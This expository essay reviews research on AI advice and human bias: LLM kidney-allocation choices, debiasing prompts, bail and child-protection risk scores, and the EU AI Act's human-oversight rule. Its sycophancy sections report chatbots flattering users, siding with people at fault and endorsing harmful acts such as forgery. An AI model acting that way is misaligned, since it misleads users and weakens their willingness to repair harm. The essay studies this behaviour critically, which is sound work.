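Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wanted to train a small model on people's own decisions about kidney allocation. A hospital could instead ask a general chatbot. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to choose between pairs of patients and compared their answers with those of participants in earlier studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers presented the work at a conference in June 2026, according to Penn State's account (Fetzer, 2026).

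When patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with people, preferring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. The exception was that Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. Models and people differed more when the considerations conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health.

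The models also showed much less uncertainty than people. In the first set of 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers, depending on the model. When the researchers allowed a coin flip, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did.

None of this proves that the models are biased. No agreed standard says how much drinking should count, so a model that weighs it differently from most people isn't necessarily wrong, and one model asked many times should be more consistent than hundreds of different people. But if many hospitals consulted the same model, a heavy drinker might lose every close decision, whereas a range of surgeons would have decided some of them in the drinker's favor.

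The researchers reduced the disagreement by training four open models further on 3,960 human decisions. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% to 77% of people's later choices. A decision tree, a far simpler program fitted to the same decisions, reached 78%. That is encouraging for Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal and suggests that a chatbot adds little when the question is always the same. The trained chatbots also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice.

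### Whether models reason about morality as well as people

Models look better when people judge the quality of their reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave 12 published moral vignettes to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3). Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would help. Ordinary people did the same task. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which were human.

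No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers used only the best of the four to six answers they had collected for each vignette.

The advantage was modest. The researchers' statistical model gives each system a score β relative to the human answers, and the chance that a judge prefers the system's answer is

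1 / (1 + e^−β).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out relevant features, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

Models may have been trained on published vignettes, and those vignettes already leave out irrelevant facts. Kilov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time no model beat the human answers at finding or weighing the relevant features, and three were significantly worse at finding them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, scoring −0.35, meaning judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

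Academic moral philosophers in the same experiment did no better than the ordinary participants on any task. That could mean that philosophers have no special skill here, or that the judges, who weren't philosophers, couldn't recognise it.

A user's account of a quarrel is more like the second set of scenarios than the first, because nobody has edited it. But all six models are now old, and neither experiment tested for bias, since neither changed a name or a gender to see whether the reasoning changed too. A model could write the better essay about both versions of the beekeeping case and still blame only the man each time.

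### Instructions that reduce bias and instructions that backfire

The easiest way to correct a model's bias is to instruct it how to reason. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The table gives the average results for eight models. A model's answers count as consistent if they favour the same outcome in both versions.

| Instruction | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Consistent |
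|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Two of the instructions helped, though part of the gain came from replacing one bias with the other. The last two were designed to counter the bias but made it worse. One was "consider the opposite", which has reduced several biases in people. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model asked for a tentative answer defaults to a cautious "no" and then generates reasons to support it. The instruction to start from a principle avoids this by putting the reasoning before the answer, but with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, double noes still rose from 49% to 90%.

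The baseline also makes the successful instructions look better than they are, because it forbade any reasoning, whereas a chatbot asked for advice normally explains itself. The row for thinking step by step is probably closer to ordinary use, and a developer can't count on further gains from that instruction.

Another remedy is to change the training. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a good chatbot showed both the preference for inaction and the preference for "no". The version trained only to predict text showed neither, and nor did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should.

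### An advisor that takes the user's side

Training on what users like has a more direct effect on advice. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common it is by checking whether replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. For example, if a user described making someone wait out of spite, a sycophantic reply would encourage it.

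Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher, which would make it about 87%. On 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had found the writer at fault, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

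They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, counting only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such a reply to 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten overall, which is still far too many for a moral advisor.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends in some other way.

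| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these judgments, and neither did telling participants that a human had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had used the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

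The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn rather than criticism making them contrite. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the critical AI may have made some people more willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The researchers measured everything straight after a single exchange.

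### Why users' preferences work against debiasing

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured how objective the advisor seemed, participants who thought it was more objective were also more affected by it.

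An assistant that corrects bias sometimes has to tell people they are in the wrong. Suppose one assistant tells a landlord that he seems to have refused a tenant because of her name, and another says he was right to trust his instincts. The landlord will probably rate the second one higher. A company that trains its model on such ratings will make the next version more agreeable, and a company that doesn't may lose the landlord to a competitor. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will fix this, and they want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before a model's release.

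Sycophancy also undermines the advisors that work from a user's own values. In Klincewicz's example, John fails to report the police officer, and an agreeable chatbot would describe that failure kindly. The forum's readers, by contrast, are strangers with no reason to please the writer.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned part of this evidence in a July letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. As the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) reports, Meng agreed that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences but doubted the human baselines, such as highly rated comments online. In their response, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an editor or assistant as well as an adviser, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The objection applies to the measurements of how sycophantic the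 models are, but not to the experiments, which compared people who had read different replies.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations in support of the user than against, with no significant trend since 2024. But when the researchers built chatbots more sycophantic than any of the other models they tested, these did not polarise participants' choices. Sycophancy may make people more confident without always changing what they choose. Alternatively, the large effects in *Science* may be due in large part to the critical replies used for comparison.

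*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models on the same 1,000 forum posts through their chat pages and through their programming interfaces (APIs). As the title indicates, sycophancy differed between the two, so an audit of one may not hold for the other.

### How biased advice affects hiring

An audit shows how a model responds, but users may ignore its responses. Maier told Dolan that nobody yet knew how much the biases in his study sway people, and Bolzoni and Capraro say the same about the biases in their own study. They also cite an experiment by Dimant (2026), which found that AI advice to be generous made people more generous but found no evidence that selfish advice made them less generous. They see another limit on AI's influence in a finding by Landes and colleagues that obviously absurd reasons can stop people from deferring to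 AI.

The most direct evidence on discrimination comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates' names and memberships suggested they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. People who had no AI, or an AI without a racial preference, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

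So the AI introduced a bias that participants hadn't shown when choosing alone. They may have been taking care to appear fair, and a recommendation may have given them an excuse to stop. Even so, the applicants would have been better off without the assistant. An agency that measured only how often its recruiters and its AI agreed would have missed the bias.

Taking an Implicit Association Test before looking at the applications helped a little, making people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes about race and status. This result is surprising, because such tests and exercises have usually changed behaviour little, and it needs to be replicated. The experiment also measured choices only while the AI was giving advice, so it can't show whether the recruiters would have kept favouring the same group without that advice.

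### Bias that stays after the AI has gone

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested whether people absorb an AI's biases in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants sorted images of imaginary tissue samples according to whether they showed signs of an invented disease. Some had help from an AI that consistently got one kind of image wrong. These participants made more errors on those images than people working alone. When the AI stopped making suggestions, they went on making the same errors.

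In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) tracked a bias as it passed from people to an algorithm and back. People looked at sets of faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers classified the sets as sad about 65% of the time. When human answers are noisy, an algorithm can predict them better by leaning towards the more common answer, which turns a slight bias into a strong one. New participants who worked with this algorithm then became more likely to judge faces as sad themselves. The effect was greater than when people interacted with other people, and participants often underestimated it.

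The same article also reports an experiment on a social judgment. When asked for pictures of financial managers, an image generator produced mostly white men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a white man from a set of faces as the probable financial manager, even though no one had stated the stereotype to them.

Good and bad influences from AI each persisted in some experiments and not in others, so these results don't show that bad influences last longer. BIT found no detectable benefit minutes after its chatbot gave good advice, and its harmful advice about the decoy subscription had no detectable lasting effect either. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's errors, but in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in their own judgments.

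In these studies, participants who absorbed a bias had usually made the same kind of judgment repeatedly with the AI's help, and then faced the same kind again. BIT, by contrast, gave its advice once per bias and then changed the problem. People seem to pick up whatever pattern the AI repeats, right or wrong, as long as the task stays the same.

There is stronger evidence for lasting benefits than for lasting harm. The detective game still reduced bias after 8 to 12 weeks, and conversations with a chatbot lowered prejudice towards undocumented immigrants for five weeks. Inherited errors have only been tracked within a single session, so nobody knows whether they would last until the next day. A fair comparison would give unbiased advice to one group and biased advice to a similar group, on the same task and for the same number of trials, and test both a month later.

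At work, however, people usually keep using the AI. A recruiter who screens applications with the same assistant every day is exposed to it repeatedly, like the participants in these experiments, but no researcher removes the assistant to test what the recruiter has learned from it.

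## Evidence from decision aids in use: courts, child protection, clinics and chatbots

Courts and child-protection agencies have given their staff computer-generated advice for years, so researchers can study people using decision aids at work, on cases with real consequences. Most of these aids are much simpler than a chatbot and produce a number without an argument for it. But judges and social workers, like chatbot users, can be biased and decide how much of the advice to follow.

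### How a judge sees a risk score

A risk score uses earlier cases to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. Its developers identify which facts about past defendants were associated with missed dates or new arrests, then assign points to each fact. In a hypothetical score, a pending charge adds one point and a recently missed court date adds two, so a defendant with both scores three.

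More than 40 US counties use the Public Safety Assessment. It scores defendants on nine factors, using points its developers derived from 750,000 cases, according to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes its use at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge receives two six-level scores, one for the risk that the defendant will miss court and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a flag for a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

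The score uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It still isn't neutral, because a group that the police watch more closely will have longer criminal records for the same conduct. The recommendation also adds a moral judgment to the prediction. Two counties could agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court but disagree about whether that justifies demanding money.

### Sentencing in Virginia

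Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing and explicitly told them the aim was to send fewer people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The scores were not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial.

The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. These changes cancelled out, so incarceration didn't fall, and Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

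Part of the explanation is that the judges weren't only trying to predict crime. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a defendant's score, but judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. This leniency is an error by the score's standard but may be correct by the judges' own, so an advisor built only to predict crime would be "correcting" a moral view that many people share.

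Race is harder to defend as a reason for leniency. The abstract of Stevenson's talk, in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), reports racial disparities both in Virginia's scores and in how judges applied them. Judges may have treated Black and white defendants just as differently without the scores, so these disparities alone don't show that the scores made sentencing less equal.

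### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's courts have used risk scores since 1976, but the scores came without a recommendation until June 2011, when a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The score was still calculated the same way, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. She compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation didn't cover.

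Decisions not to demand money rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the scores in about 80% of cases before this was required. After accounting for the other 20%, she attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency also increased by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though any judge could already see without the score that they were low-risk.

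Albright thinks the recommendation changed who gets the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake and may hold the judge responsible. A judge who followed an official recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The judge can follow the recommendation without changing any beliefs about the defendant, so following it has little to do with weighing reasons or trusting the advisor.

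However, judges didn't extend this leniency equally. Albright's earlier study of the same policy (2019) found that they were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson, quoted in The Intercept (2020), said that judges read "moderate" as low risk if the defendant was white and as a sign of higher risk if the defendant was Black. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Albright's results suggested that racial gaps in bail became wider than before the recommendations, and wider than if judges had followed every recommendation.

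Judges see more than the score, so two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that matter, such as what the police say they did. Still, the same recommendation helped one group more than the other because judges chose when to follow it. This is what one would expect if people accept advice selectively, like the manager in the earlier example who takes the corrections that suit his prejudices.

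The overrides also greatly reduced the policy's effect on releases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that Kentucky's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendations. Albright's larger effects are on whether judges required money bail, which differs from whether defendants were released because some can pay.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

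In a trial in Dane County, Greiner, Imai and others randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. They calculated its recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge hadn't seen it. The table is based on the 1,891 cases in the interim data.

| Share of cases | Judge without the advice | Judge with the advice |
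|---|---|---|
| The formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| The judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| The judge and the formula disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the advice made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but the judge required cash bail about as often as before. In most disagreements, the formula's advice was harsher than the judge's decision.

It is hard to tell whether the decisions got better. If a defendant gets a signature bond and then misses court, the judge made a mistake, at least in hindsight. But if the judge demands cash, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back without it. Similarly, employers don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed.

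Randomization offers a way around this. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and in both groups the same unknown number, *N*, would behave well if they got a signature bond. These figures are invented:

- Without the advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. The judge has therefore wrongly demanded cash from *N* − 600 people, and total errors are 150 + (*N* − 600) = *N* − 450.
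- With the advice, the judge again gives signature bonds to 750 people, but 620 behave well and 130 don't. Total errors are 130 + (*N* − 620) = *N* − 490.

The advice has prevented 40 errors, whatever *N* is. Nobody can calculate either error rate on its own, but *N* cancels out when we subtract one rate from the other.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They also estimated that the formula alone would generally have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who didn't need that pressure. An LLM deciding alone would also have done worse than the judge.

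An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, although the advice may have widened an existing gap between men and women. The trial counted every error equally, so someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is much worse than releasing a risky one might judge the results differently. The evidence is also mainly about one judge, who may have been better than most.

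Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on courts and found little sign that tools giving judges a score or a recommendation have changed bail or sentencing decisions much. A system that discussed each case with judges might have a larger effect, good or bad.

### A child-protection tool that seems to have helped

The most favourable evidence comes from a county in Colorado where social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They meet in teams of about five and have only minutes for each family. They investigate about 30% of reports, and a mistake can leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that doesn't need one.

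*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial conducted there with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For roughly half the families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The score was based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race or what the caller had just reported. A team member looked it up after the team had heard the whole report. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

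Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by hospital records, which the agency neither kept nor used. This matters because a family that an agency investigates more often will have more problems on file, so the agency's own records partly reflect its biases. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, though that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrowly significant (*p* = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high levels of harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers hadn't preregistered that comparison.

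The score may have narrowed disparities in harm. Without it, Hispanic children, girls and children from poor families suffered more harm than other children, and Black children appeared to as well. With the score, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but the reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that the reductions were jointly highly significant, but Grimon and Mills later found that this result came from an error in how their software had run the test, and they corrected it.

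In the same trial, among children with below-average scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Teams with the score investigated the two groups at similar rates. This is what a debiasing tool should do, since the score gave the teams evidence that these children were at low risk. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller.

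The teams seem to have achieved these results by getting better at choosing among families with similar scores. They weren't simply following the score, since they investigated the same share of families as before and weren't more likely to investigate children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had no score. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later.

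One possible reason is that when a score was available, the teams' notes were more likely to mention siblings, custody, and whether a problem was old or new. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a long family history, so they could focus on what the caller had reported. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

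The score seems to have helped workers only while they were using it, though the estimates are imprecise. The same workers saw the score for some families and not for others. If using it had taught them to decide better, their decisions about the families without a score should have improved too, and the difference between the groups should have shrunk over time. The difference stayed about the same for the first three-quarters of the trial, and workers said they hadn't consciously changed how they handled the families without a score.

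### Screeners who corrected a tool's racial gap

A similar tool has been in use since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Critics feared that it would carry past discrimination into new decisions. Cheng, Stapleton and their co-authors compared the decisions staff made using the tool with those the tool alone would have produced. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with corrected data the county sent later. The table gives the corrected figures for cases in which staff had a choice.

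| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. In interviews, they said they considered everything they knew about a family, including the current allegation, and adjusted for what the tool left out. When a technical fault produced some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones, unlike the puzzle-solvers who accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

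But the table also shows that the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived. Staff prevented the tool from widening it, which is not evidence that the tool made staff fairer. The tool-only figures are hypothetical too, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone.

Correcting the data reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to scoring staff on their ability to predict foster care, because staff are trying to decide whether a child needs help now.

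*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion from nearly ten years of data. Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children, and afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The racial gap in how often children were removed from their homes within three months fell by about half.

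The county also seems to have got better at choosing which families to investigate. The share of reports that staff dismissed and that ended with a child in foster care within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. So the gap didn't close just because staff started overlooking Black children in danger.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else that happened around 2016 could have contributed. The overall gap in investigations grew again in later years, and the improvement lasted only for the reports with the highest scores, where the county had made investigation the default unless a supervisor approves an exception. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose a financial interest in a company that does such work. Vaithianathan's team also built the Colorado tool, so independent trials of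 similar tools would be valuable.

### What may explain the different results

No study has compared these tools directly, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One likely factor is how much useful information the tool added. The Colorado teams had a few minutes and a large number of old records, and the score summarised what they had no time to read. A bail judge looking at a short criminal record may learn much less from a number calculated from it. In Kentucky, the 2011 recommendation contained no new information.

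It also matters whether the person has information that the tool lacks. The Colorado score left out the current allegation, and everyone involved knew it, so the teams had a clear reason to keep thinking. Kentucky's score classed people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity that helps defendants, told The Intercept that her homeless clients come back when they have help. A judge has to know about that help to correct the score, and will otherwise repeat its mistake.

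Screeners in Allegheny County used their discretion to narrow the tool's racial gap, while judges in Kentucky seem to have used theirs to widen one, so a general rule such as "keep a human in charge" or "follow the algorithm" is hard to defend. Grimon and Mills estimate that if the score alone had decided cases in Colorado, more Hispanic and low-income families would have been investigated without any clear benefit to children. In Kentucky, judges would probably have been fairer if they had followed every recommendation. Allegheny's gains lasted where it used a compromise, a default for the highest scores that allows exceptions but makes them harder.

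Finally, people respond to who gets blamed and who gets hurt. Judges may end up in the newspapers for releasing someone dangerous, but they rarely hear about it when they jail someone harmless, because a jailed defendant has no chance to prove them wrong. That defendant may lose a job or a home. Good advice about risk doesn't remove this reason to be harsh, though Albright's results suggest that an official recommendation can weaken it. In Colorado, the whole team had to agree on each decision, which may have made individual workers less afraid of being blamed. A landlord consulting a chatbot has no official recommendation to point to and no colleagues to persuade, and the tenant bears almost all the harm of a wrongful refusal.

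### Whether doctors lose skill after working with AI

None of these studies took the aid away from people who had grown used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which studied Polish doctors at four centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

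After the AI arrived, the centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its arrival with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A 6-point drop is large enough to matter for patients, and it was among the first signs of such a loss in real medical practice. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts may become less attentive without them, which would mean that automation bias persists after the AI is switched off.

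But the doctors and patients in this comparison weren't randomly assigned, so patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower share than they had found alone a few months earlier. This suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build.

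A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups unaided. Even a clear result would only be about spotting shapes on a screen, whereas Vallor worried about moral skill, which nobody has measured in this way.

### What chatbot conversations reveal

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which also carried out the research. They looked for signs that a conversation might leave users with false beliefs, replace their values with the chatbot's, or lead them to act in ways they wouldn't have chosen.

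Users who hand over value judgments ask, for example, whether they are a bad person or whether their partner is in the wrong, and accept the answer. Severe cases appeared in roughly one in 2,100 conversations. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have almost 5,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were much more common, and all these problems were more frequent in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. This fits the sycophancy experiments, in which people preferred the advisor that took their side.

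An earlier Anthropic study, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), found that Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. This doesn't prove that Claude was sycophantic, because most people who ask for advice may not need correcting.

Logs like these are good evidence of what people ask for and what they get, and they avoid artificial laboratory dilemmas, but they can't show whether the advice made anyone fairer. A log contains one side of a quarrel and usually ends before the user does anything. A user who writes "you're right, I'll tell him tonight" may have thought about it for weeks, may have also asked three friends, or may change their mind in the morning. Logs also lack a control group, so nobody knows what the user would have decided without the chatbot.

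Bias is especially hard to see in a single conversation. If a landlord asks whether to refuse a tenant and the chatbot says yes, the log doesn't show what the chatbot would have said about a tenant with a different name. An audit could test this by changing the name in real conversations, but it wouldn't show whether users follow the advice. To measure that, a company would have to vary the advice at random and find out, with users' consent, what they did afterwards.

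### The law's reliance on human review

Many laws deal with the risk of bad machine advice by requiring a person to review it. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and courts. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the system too much.

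This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk under the Act just because a landlord asks it about a tenant, so most everyday moral advice falls outside Article 14.

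The evidence for this approach is mixed. Allegheny's screeners caught problems that the tool would have caused on its own, which is what the law is meant to achieve. Kentucky's judges were also free to override their recommendations, but did so in a way that disadvantaged Black defendants. A right to overrule the tool protects people only if the reviewer is less biased than the tool in the cases where they disagree.

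Awareness is also a weak safeguard, because warning people about a bias has rarely been enough to stop it. The Colorado teams had more than a warning, since they trained on examples in which the score would mislead them, had information that the score lacked, and needed their colleagues to agree. Article 14 doesn't require an agency to check whether its reviewers improve the decisions. An agency could check by recording the system's advice and the reviewer's decision, then comparing how often reviewers overrule the same advice for people of different groups.
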